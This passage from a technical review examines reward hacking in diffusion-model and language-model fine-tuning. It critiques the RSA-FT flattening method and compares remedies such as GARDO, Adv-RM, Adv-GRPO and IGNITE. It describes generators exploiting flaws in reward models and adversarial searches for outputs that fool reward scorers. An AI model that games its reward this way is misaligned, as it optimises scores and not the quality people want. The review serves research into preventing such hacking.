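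The image step contains no such penalty, yet using it alone gave 85% of AlignProp's gain in HPSv2.1. If the step changes a typical colour value by only about 1/350 of a grey level, it is unlikely to have caused that improvement. A baseline run that went badly by chance would explain the results at least as well, and Kim and Sim report no repeated runs that could rule this out.

The other baselines also look undertrained. Wu and colleagues trained the same generator with the same four methods, giving each two hours on four A100 GPUs. On prompts from HPSv2's benchmark, they reached these HPSv2.1 scores without any flattening:

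| Method | Wu and colleagues, no flattening | Kim and Sim, no flattening | Kim and Sim, RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 39.02 | 26.87 | 28.28 |
| AlignProp | 34.04 | 24.93 | 32.02 |
| ReFL | 39.18 to 39.43 | 34.95 | 35.81 |
| DRTune | 40.63 | 34.93 | 35.57 |

Both groups used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32 images, but Wu and colleagues trained adapters of rank 128, while Kim and Sim used rank 4. Wu and colleagues' version of DRaFT-LV also differed from Kim and Sim's by sampling the last denoising step twice. A higher training score doesn't mean better pictures, and some of the increase may well come from reward hacking. But reward hacking gets worse as optimisation continues, so remedies should be tested on runs that go at least this far.

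One rough way to allow for better optimisation is to compare PickScores at equal HPSv2.1 scores. ReFL without RSA-FT gained 0.124 points of PickScore for every point of HPSv2.1 on HPD, and 0.078 on DrawBench. If PickScore is assumed to rise with HPSv2.1 at these rates, RSA-FT beat the predicted PickScore in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was DRTune on HPD, which fell short by 0.07. Six of the seven margins above the prediction were below 0.2, equivalent to at most a 55% preference, and the seventh was AlignProp's 0.44 on HPD. So better optimisation probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in PickScore, but the unexplained part is small.

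### Larger generators and several rewards

Kim and Sim tested only ReFL and DRTune, the two more stable methods, on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.1-dev. Each run used 4 images per update for 2,000 updates, a tenth as many images in total as the runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table cells again list HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward scores. The SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 results are for HPD prompts, but Kim and Sim don't name the prompt set for the Flux results.

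| Generator | Untrained | ReFL | ReFL with RSA-FT | DRTune | DRTune with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 28.92 / 22.56 / 0.921 | 31.21 / 22.66 / 1.039 | 32.66 / 23.08 / 1.111 | 32.36 / 22.78 / 1.095 | 33.74 / 22.94 / 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 30.48 / 22.40 / 1.123 | 31.22 / 22.37 / 1.151 | 31.43 / 22.41 / 1.168 | 31.31 / 22.33 / 1.162 | 31.86 / 22.41 / 1.212 |
| Flux.1-dev | 29.76 / 22.51 / 0.906 | 30.16 / 22.57 / 0.913 | 30.32 / 22.64 / 0.932 | 29.99 / 22.59 / 0.926 | 30.25 / 22.67 / 0.961 |

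RSA-FT raised every score, though the differences are tiny on the two newer generators. On Stable Diffusion 3, both methods without RSA-FT raised HPSv2.1 but slightly lowered PickScore, a pattern that Kim and Sim describe as hacking. Adding RSA-FT raised PickScore to 0.01 above the untrained model's.

The gains printed beside the Stable Diffusion 3 scores for HPSv2.1 and ImageReward are wrong because they repeat the gains for SDXL. For DRTune on DrawBench, for example, the table lists a gain of 1.54 in HPSv2.1, but the score rose by only 0.41, from 29.48 to 29.89. The CVPR version has the same error. The printed gains therefore make RSA-FT appear to have helped Stable Diffusion 3 several times as much as it did.

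The choice of radius also slightly favours RSA-FT, because Kim and Sim compared radii on the same HPD test prompts they used for their main results. They tested three radii for each perturbation on Stable Diffusion 3. With the image step at ρ = 0.1, HPSv2.1 and PickScore were both lower than with unperturbed DRTune. All three radii for the weight step raised both scores above that baseline.

Another test combined several training rewards, weighted as Clark and colleagues had chosen. PickScore was one of them, so ImageReward was the only independent check. With HPSv2 and PickScore as rewards, RSA-FT raised ImageReward from 1.197 to 1.207 for ReFL and from 1.217 to 1.259 for DRTune. With the aesthetic score added, ImageReward rose from 1.198 to 1.226 for ReFL and from 1.192 to 1.268 for DRTune. Flattening still seems to help slightly when the rewards can compensate for one another's weaknesses.

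### Distance from the original images

When a generator hacks its reward, its images usually drift away from those it made before fine-tuning. Kim and Sim measured this drift with the Fréchet and kernel Inception distances (FID and KID), which compare the features that an image classifier extracts from two sets of images. Lower values mean the fine-tuned model's images are closer to the original model's.

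| Method | FID, without and with RSA-FT | KID, without and with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 76.36, 48.70 | 0.0513, 0.0006 |
| DRTune | 88.82, 92.92 | 0.0074, 0.0099 |

With ReFL, RSA-FT kept the images much closer to the originals. If this run also scored higher, as the other ReFL runs did, that would be good evidence against reward hacking. RSA-FT moved the images slightly further from the originals when used with DRTune, so smaller drift can't be the general reason RSA-FT raises scores.

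The two measures also give conflicting results for the runs without RSA-FT. DRTune's images are further from the originals than ReFL's by FID, but ReFL's are seven times as far away as DRTune's by KID. Small samples could cause this, because FID overestimates distance when there are few images. Kim and Sim don't report the number of images or name the generator.

### What 17 raters preferred

In the human study, 17 people compared pictures from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, each fine-tuned with and without RSA-FT. They preferred the look of the RSA-FT pictures in 57.2% to 65.4% of comparisons, depending on the generator and method, and judged them a better match for the prompt in 56.9% to 67.9%.

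All eight human results favour RSA-FT, and they are more favourable than the automatic scores. PickScore's gains for the same generators and methods range from 0.04 to 0.42, which correspond to predicted preferences of 51% to 60%. I consider the human results the best evidence that RSA-FT improves pictures and doesn't merely raise scores.

But the study is small, and Kim and Sim describe it as supporting evidence that lacks the statistical power for firm conclusions. They don't report how many comparisons each person made. If each rater judged 5 pairs per condition, a share of 57.2% could easily be due to chance. With 20 pairs each, it would be about 2.7 standard errors above 50%, but that calculation treats one person's answers as independent, which they are not.

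The raters also saw no pictures from the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, or from DRaFT-LV or AlignProp, the two methods that supposedly showed hacking. They compared fine-tuned models only with each other, so we can't tell from their votes whether fine-tuning without RSA-FT had made the pictures worse than the original model's, which is what reward hacking would mean.

### Missing comparisons

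RSA-FT is meant to keep the generator out of sharp regions. But Kim and Sim report S1 only for ordinary DRaFT-K training, not for RSA-FT, so we don't know whether those runs ended in flatter regions. Computing S1 for the finished models would take far less work than any of the training runs.

The RSA-FT runs also used roughly twice as much computation as the ordinary runs, because each pair followed the same training protocol. It would be fairer to let the ordinary runs train for up to twice as long, as Foret and colleagues did in their tests of SAM, particularly for AlignProp, whose score had barely begun to rise. More updates could worsen the images from a run that already shows reward hacking, so it would also be useful to compare checkpoints with equal HPSv2 scores.

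Kim and Sim also did not try Gaussian noise or random perturbations of the same size, so it is unclear whether any small disturbance of the training would have worked as well.

Wu and colleagues used something close to a random perturbation when they trained SDXL with DRTune on HPSv2.1. SDXL's images are 1024 pixels wide and the reward model takes images 224 pixels wide, so they shifted each image by a random 0 to 5 pixels before shrinking it. This is a form of flattening because, on average, it trains the generator on the mean score over shifts that hardly anyone would notice. It needs no extra passes through either network.

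They also stopped training early to avoid reward hacking, and used the adapters at 70% strength when generating images. On 400 prompts with three raters each, people preferred the adapted model's images to the original SDXL's 69% of the time. The margin was smallest for photographs, perhaps because of a bias in the reward model. Wu and colleagues didn't test the random shift separately, so we don't know how much it contributed to the improvement.

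### Remedies that leave the reward landscape alone

Early stopping is the simplest alternative to flattening. *DiT-Air* (2025) describes fine-tuning with HPSv2's gradients on the 2,000 prompts where the generator scored worst. HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, so the researchers ended training early. The final model had fewer structural artefacts and followed prompts better.

Another common remedy is a KL penalty, which holds the generator close to the original model. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that this also slows the growth of the reward. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, try to avoid that cost by penalising only the images whose scores look untrustworthy. For each image x in a batch, they compute

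U(x) = w(x) − ½[w₁(x) + w₂(x)],

where w(x) is the share of the other images that x beats on the training reward, and w₁(x) and w₂(x) are its shares on the aesthetic score and ImageReward. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two, its uncertainty U is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The KL penalty initially applies to the 10% of images with the highest U. This share grows when the average uncertainty rises above its recent range, and shrinks when it falls below.

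GARDO also regularly replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current generator, at least once every 100 updates, so the penalty doesn't hold training back indefinitely. To encourage variety, it multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from the most similar image for the same prompt, so near-duplicates get little reinforcement even if they score highly.

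Like S1, the uncertainty U is meant to identify less trustworthy scores, but it can detect different errors. If the training reward overrates every picture of a six-fingered hand, S1 stays low, but U is high if the other two models rank such pictures low. U does not detect errors that all three models share. This is a risk with artefacts, because Hong and colleagues found that every type of reward they studied gave high scores to unrealistic artefacts.

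He and colleagues tested GARDO with policy-gradient training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In one experiment the reward was GenEval, which uses an object detector to check that a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. These are the results after 2,000 updates:

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
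| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 22.50 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Training without a penalty led to much clearer reward hacking than in any of Kim and Sim's baselines, with PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 and diversity all falling below the untrained model's levels. GARDO kept the full gain in GenEval and recovered most of the loss in PickScore and HPSv3, though both scores still ended slightly below the untrained model's. These two scores are fairer checks than ImageReward, which GARDO uses to decide which images to penalise. The ordinary KL penalty did better than GARDO on all three preference scores but raised GenEval only to 0.81 in the same number of updates.

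When the reward was for rendering text correctly, accuracy after 600 updates was 0.92 with GARDO and 0.93 without a penalty. PickScore was 22.41 with GARDO, about the same as before training, and 21.82 without a penalty. After 1,400 updates, GARDO's accuracy had risen to 0.96, but its PickScore had fallen from 22.41 to 22.31 and its HPSv3 score from 9.75 to 9.51. So GARDO seems to slow reward hacking but not stop it entirely.

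Other remedies change the update or add information to it. Policy-gradient methods usually limit how far one update can change the probability of an image. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* explains that in Flow-GRPO the ratio of new to old probabilities drifts below 1, so a limit centred on 1 stops working properly. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) rescales this ratio, and models trained with it scored better on separate quality measures at similar training rewards. The survey also describes DDRL, which penalises the generator for giving low probability to real images. Its developers tested it with 10,000 human evaluations, far more than the RSA-FT study can have included.

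Adding other rewards has had mixed results. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that training on GenEval alone led to missing backgrounds and repetitive structures, while adding a human-preference reward such as HPS gave richer scenes that still contained the requested objects. But when He and colleagues combined a reward for correct text with the aesthetic score and ImageReward, the generator learned to render text correctly much more slowly than with GARDO.

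None of these studies compares its method with a flattened reward. Kim and Sim discuss GARDO only to point out that such methods often need extra modules or training losses. The closest overlap is on Flux.1-dev, which both groups trained with HPSv2 as the reward. He and colleagues found that, on scores not used in its training, GARDO beat both the untrained model and Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. But they used policy gradients and different prompts, so their results are weak evidence of how GARDO would compare with RSA-FT.

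GARDO's selective penalty could be compared directly with RSA-FT. GARDO's uncertainty measure needs only scores, so a reward-gradient method could use it to select images and penalise changes in the denoising network's output for those images alone. Researchers could train one generator on HPSv2 with this penalty and another with RSA-FT, using the same amount of computation for each, then ask people to compare the pictures at equal HPSv2 scores.

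## Training the reward model itself to be less sensitive

Retraining changes the reward model's weights φ, which RSA-FT leaves fixed, and can reduce the slope itself, even for a linear reward. Developers do this once, before fine-tuning, and can then use the same reward model for many generators. But a less sensitive reward model may also be worse at telling good pictures from bad ones.

### Penalising the slope of an image-quality scorer

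Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, tried this on networks that rate the quality of a single image without a prompt or an undistorted original for comparison. For each training image, they minimise

usual loss + λ‖g‖₁²,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient g and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the slope that matters when the limit applies to each colour value separately.

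Training with the exact penalty requires second derivatives, since the program has to know how the slope changes with φ. Liu and colleagues avoid them with a finite difference:

‖g‖₁ ≈ |r(x + hd) − r(x)| / h,

where d contains the sign of each entry of g and h is a small step size. One backward pass gives d. If the program then treats d as fixed, the penalty contains only two ordinary scores, and standard backpropagation can differentiate both with respect to φ.

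They trained four scorers on photographs with human ratings and tested them on held-out photographs. They then altered the test images slightly in the direction that changes the score fastest. Each cell below gives the result without the penalty, then with it. Agreement is a rank correlation, and the ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Scorer | Agreement with people, unaltered images | Typical change in score after alteration | Agreement between scores before and after |
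|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.899, 0.859 | 19.2, 7.9 | 0.043, 0.941 |
| DBCNN | 0.866, 0.856 | 32.8, 19.1 | −0.333, 0.227 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.832, 0.820 | 48.1, 37.0 | −0.429, −0.426 |
| MANIQA | 0.876, 0.871 | 15.5, 6.6 | 0.428, 0.878 |

The penalty helped HyperIQA the most. With it, HyperIQA's ranking of the altered images nearly matched its original ranking, whereas the two were almost unrelated without it. HyperIQA's agreement with people also fell the most. The penalty made LinearityIQA's scores move less, but its ranking changed just as much as it did without the penalty. Rank correlation is the better test because a scorer can reduce the movement by squeezing its scores closer together, without making its ranking any more stable.

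The penalty's effect also depends on the step size h. For DBCNN, reducing h from 0.01 to 0.001 cut the typical change in score after alteration from 19.1 to 7.4, but lowered agreement with people on unaltered images from 0.856 to 0.788. With h = 0.1, the typical change was 28.8, close to the 32.8 without a penalty. A long step can miss a steep slope that reverses along the way, as in the ripple example.

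### Why stability costs accuracy

The earlier two-class example suggests why accuracy falls. There, the best linear classifier gave the visible feature a weight of 1 and the invisible one a weight of 400. If training minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared slope, each weight becomes proportional to

feature's average / (feature's variance + λ).

With λ = 0.01, these values are 1/(1 + 0.01) and 0.01/(0.000025 + 0.01), or about 0.990 and 0.998, so the classifier is about equally steep along both features. The penalty reduces the invisible feature's weight far more because a pattern with a tiny amplitude can influence the score only through a large slope. But that pattern helped predict the class, so accuracy falls from 98.7% to 84.4% if both features follow normal distributions.

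This loss of accuracy may be acceptable for reward fine-tuning. The invisible feature predicts people's choices only as long as nobody optimises for it. Once a generator learns to add the feature to every picture, it no longer predicts those choices, and the extra accuracy disappears.

Some faint patterns do matter to people, such as mild sensor noise and compression marks, and a quality scorer should detect them. Liu and colleagues assume that people would rate an altered image the same as the original, and they chose alterations that left most images structurally very similar to the originals. A scorer that learns to ignore all such changes may also overlook slight but real defects, which could explain part of the loss on unaltered images.

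Liu and colleagues did not train a generator on their flattened scorers, so we don't yet know whether the penalty reduces reward hacking. A text-to-image reward model could use the same penalty alongside the Bradley–Terry loss.

### Better gradients from a robust classifier

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) provides more direct evidence that a less sensitive scorer can improve pictures. In classifier guidance, the sampler adds a gradient at every denoising step to raise the probability that a classifier gives to the desired class. The picture follows the gradient of a learned score, as in reward-gradient fine-tuning, but the generator's weights stay the same.

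One proof shows that a classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy, so ordinary training gives no reason to trust them. Similarly, the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine a reward's slope around the training images. Adversarial training does constrain the gradients, because it uses them to alter each training image. If a small change in a steep, meaningless direction fools the classifier, the training loss rises.

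A sampler needs a classifier that works on half-finished pictures, so Kawar and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet photographs with varying amounts of diffusion noise. They altered each noisy picture in up to seven steps, kept the total change to a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, and stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Without this early stop, the alterations could overwhelm the classifier at the start of training, especially on very noisy pictures.

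The resulting gradients were much less noisy than an ordinary classifier's and highlighted parts of the object that people associate with its class. Researchers call this property "perceptually aligned gradients". We would hope to see it if training had removed the classifier's steep responses to invisible changes in the image and kept its responses to meaningful ones.

The robust classifier improved the images modestly. The Fréchet distance (FID) to real images fell from 5.91 without guidance to 2.97 with an ordinary classifier and 2.85 with the robust one. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, rose from 0.78 with the ordinary classifier to 0.82 with the robust one. Recall, which measures variety, fell from 0.59 to 0.56. In a survey of 200 image pairs with 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's image, 32.4% favoured the ordinary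 one's, and the rest expressed no preference.

Kawar and colleagues used the guidance strength that worked best for each classifier, 1 for the robust one and 0.5 for the ordinary one. Stronger guidance generally makes images more realistic and less varied, so the difference in strength may account for part of both changes. Kawar and colleagues suggest extending the method to CLIP, which would be a natural test for image rewards because PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP.

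### Adding the reward model's mistakes to its training data

Small worst-case changes are only one kind of adversarial example. For language models, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for entire answers that a reward model overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, works like this:

1. They use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low.
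2. They keep the answers on which the two reward models disagree far more than usual.
3. They pair each of these with an ordinary answer, label the ordinary one as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data.
4. They retrain the reward model from scratch and search again.

After two rounds, the search no longer found successful examples. The method needs no new human labels, but Bukharin and colleagues checked its assumption with human judges. For three leading reward models, the judges agreed in 79% to 100% of the sampled pairs that the model had preferred the worse answer.

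Language models trained on the improved reward kept gaining quality for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary reward model. When a larger reward model stood in for human judgment, peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that reward hacking began later. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs are too similar.

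Adv-RM corrects the scores of overrated answers rather than flattening the reward. These answers are visibly bad, so retraining lowers the score across a whole region, even where it was flat. This can correct errors that no slope penalty would detect, such as a score that doesn't drop when a hand has a sixth finger. But it misses any error that both reward models share.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether protection against one kind of change extends to others. For most kinds of change, they added the penalty

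max(0, r(x̃) − r(x))²,

where x is the original text and x̃ the altered one. This penalises the reward model only when the alteration raises the score. They also trained against small worst-case changes to the numerical vectors that represent the words inside the network, which is the closest equivalent to small pixel changes.

That vector-based training raised the average number of simple text edits needed to fool a reward model with 3 billion parameters from 98 to 148. It hardly helped against irrelevant inserted sentences, which raised the score in 2.0% of cases, down from 2.3%. Training directly on inserted sentences reduced the rate to 0.03%.

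Combining four kinds of training protected against the widest range of attacks. The success rate of simple edits dropped from 93% to 63%, and inserted sentences again succeeded only 0.03% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. But a search that replaced words with plausible alternatives still succeeded in 97% of cases.

Tamber and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with the ordinary and the combined reward models. The combined reward models kept the language model closer to its starting point, and a second language model, acting as judge, preferred its answers. Under the stronger of two KL penalties, the judge preferred answers from the language model tuned with the moderately trained combined reward model 46.1% of the time, and answers from the one tuned with the ordinary reward model 39.9% of the time. A more strongly trained combined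 reward model gave similar results, although it predicted preferences on unaltered text slightly worse than the ordinary one did. Robustness therefore seems to have a benefit that tests on fixed pairs don't measure.

Part of this should be easier with images. Pixel values are continuous, so a single gradient step can find a harmful small change, whereas finding a harmful word change in text requires a search. Researchers also wouldn't need to train a special model to find larger mistakes, because any fine-tuning run that continues for too long produces images that the reward model scores too highly.

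Labelling those pictures automatically is harder. If PickScore were used to check HPSv2, the two might share errors, particularly over structural artefacts, so people or a dedicated artefact detector would have to label such pairs. Tamber and colleagues' results also suggest that training against faint pixel changes won't teach a reward model to penalise extra limbs. The reward model would need separate examples of those.

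### Retraining the reward alongside the generator

A reward model that is robust at the start of fine-tuning may have to score new kinds of images as the generator changes. Adv-GRPO, the method in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, therefore keeps updating the reward model. When training Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the reward, it compares the average score of generated images with that of reference images. If the generated images score higher, which it treats as a sign of reward hacking, it adjusts the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the reference images higher and the generated ones lower.

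Suppose the generator has learned to oversaturate its colours. Oversaturation now distinguishes its images from the reference images, so updating the reward model lowers the reward for it. Nobody has to identify the flaw in advance, as long as the reference images lack it.

The researchers made eight reference images per prompt with another generator, Qwen-Image. This changes what the reward measures, since each update trains PickScore to recognise images that resemble Qwen-Image's, whether or not people would prefer them. Another version replaces the preference model with a small classifier, which is trained on features from DINO, a general-purpose vision network, to tell reference images from generated ones. The classifier's output is the reward.

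Human evaluators preferred the look of images from the generator trained with the DINO reward to that of the original model's images in 72.4% of comparisons. They also preferred the DINO version to a generator fine-tuned on the reference images more than 70% of the time, for both looks and image quality, so imitating the references directly doesn't explain the gain.

The PickScore version kept some of PickScore's bias. Evaluators found its images more attractive than the original model's but lower in quality. The 70% win rate for image quality reported earlier was against Flow-GRPO, which had degraded the images further. A KL penalty was not an easy substitute for Adv-GRPO, because it held the PickScore to 21.84, barely above the original model's 21.70, while Adv-GRPO reached 22.78.

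These updates train the reward to separate two sets of images, not to be flatter, and the easiest way to separate them may be to respond steeply to a faint difference. This would matter little to Adv-GRPO, which uses policy gradients and needs only the scores. A reward-gradient method would follow the steep gradient directly, so it would probably also need a slope penalty.

### Sensitivity to the reward model's own weights

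The methods above alter the reward model's input. Altering its weights φ instead shows how firmly the training data determined a score.

Researchers have developed this idea in offline optimisation, where engineers fit a model to the results of past experiments and then search for a design with a higher predicted score. Here x is the design, r is the predicted score and r* is the result of a real experiment. Maximising r leads away from the designs already tested, towards ones that r may overrate, which is the same problem as reward hacking.

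In *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) define sensitivity as the probability that random noise in φ shifts the average score by more than a chosen threshold. They train the model to keep this probability low, while a second optimisation adjusts the noise to maximise the probability.

Their later method, IGNITE, uses the worst case instead of a probability. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, measure

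max |E[r(x; φ + ε)] − E[r(x; φ)]| ≈ ρ_w‖∂E[r]/∂φ‖,

where the maximum runs over all weight changes ε of length at most ρ_w and the average runs over the designs in the data. They minimise the prediction error while keeping this quantity below 0.1, with ρ_w = 0.05. The length of the gradient with respect to φ must therefore stay below 2. A multiplier strengthens the penalty whenever the gradient exceeds the limit and weakens it again when the gradient is below.

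Some weight change ε within the radius might turn the fitted model into the true function, so that r*(x) = r(x; φ + ε). If it does, and no change within the radius moves the average score by more than 0.1, the average of r is within 0.1 of the average of r*.

This guarantee holds only if the true reward r* lies within the neighbourhood. A radius of 0.05 is small for a network with many weights, so r* may lie outside it, or no setting of the weights may reproduce r* at all. A larger radius is more likely to include r*, but it is harder to keep the score stable across it.

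The guarantee also covers only the average score. If r overrates half the designs by 1 and underrates the other half by 1, its average is exactly right, but an optimiser will favour the overrated half. For image rewards, the average score is an even poorer target, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. It would make more sense to limit how much a weight change can alter the score difference between two images for the same prompt.

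The experiments are more encouraging. Dao and colleagues added IGNITE to 11 optimisation methods on four tasks, two with simulated robot shapes and two with DNA sequences. The benchmark evaluates every final design independently of the fitted model, so the results measure r* and not just r. IGNITE improved the best design in 35 of the 44 combinations of method and task, made no difference in 5 and made 4 slightly worse. Where it helped, the average gain was 1.9 percentage points on a normalised scale, and the largest was 9.6.

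The largest gain from applying SAM to the model's training loss was 7.9 points. In the same case, two ordinary penalties on the size of the weights gained 5.2 and 4.2 points, so any reasonable way of restraining the weights seems to give much of the improvement. Many of the smaller gains are well below the variation between runs.

IGNITE reduced sensitivity at the designs the optimiser found, which is where it matters. On one of the DNA tasks with plain gradient ascent, measured sensitivity fell from 1.07 to 0.63. But tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.01 made some results worse than with no constraint, because the model no longer fitted the data well.

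### When a reward is too flat

A generator can't learn anything from a perfectly flat reward, which gives every picture the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a less extreme version of this problem in language models. It measures reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a generator's outputs for the same prompt. Accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks those outputs, so a reward can rank every pair correctly and still have almost no variance.

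The paper proves that when policy-gradient training starts with a low variance V, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times V^(−1/3). If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both r and r* because the generator's weights hardly move.

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as a stand-in for true preference, then compressed its scores without changing their order. The compressed reward had perfect accuracy but a variance of 0.111. An ordinary trained reward model had a variance of 0.630 but ranked only 66% of the generator's own outputs correctly. Training with this less accurate model raised true preference much faster than training with the compressed reward. In the first couple of epochs, some imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward,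 but over longer training their benefit levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking.

Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so Razin and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Scale matters less in reward-gradient fine-tuning if the optimiser adjusts its steps to the size of the gradient, as the widely used Adam does. Such adjustments cannot restore a useful direction that the reward model's training has flattened more than the others.

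Slope and variance are related, but they depend on different directions. If C is the covariance matrix of the images that a generator produces for one prompt, and these images are close together, the reward variance is approximately

V ≈ gᵀCg.

A steep direction contributes to V only if the generator's images differ along it. The earlier gradient has a component of 5 along fine pixel noise and 1 along a shift to warmer colours, so the slope is √26, or about 5.1. If the images vary independently along these two directions, with standard deviations of 0.001 for the noise and 1 for the colour shift, the variance is 25 × 0.000001 + 1, or 1.000025.

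There are two ways to reduce this slope to 1. One is to remove the reward's response to the noise, which leaves the variance at 1, so the reward separates the images as well as before. The other is to divide every score by 5.1, which reduces the variance to about 0.04 and leaves the noise component five times as large as the colour component. A penalty on total slope is the same for both, so only the fit to human choices counts against shrinking every score.

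Training should therefore penalize sensitivity only to changes that people can't see, such as a shift of one pixel or alterations of less than a grey level. Penalizing sensitivity to larger changes could teach a reward model to ignore a misspelled sign or a missing finger. After retraining, developers could check that the score moves less under invisible changes and that the gaps between good and bad pictures for the same prompt have not shrunk. The second check is needed because dividing every score by 5.1 would also make the score move less, but it would shrink those gaps by the same factor.
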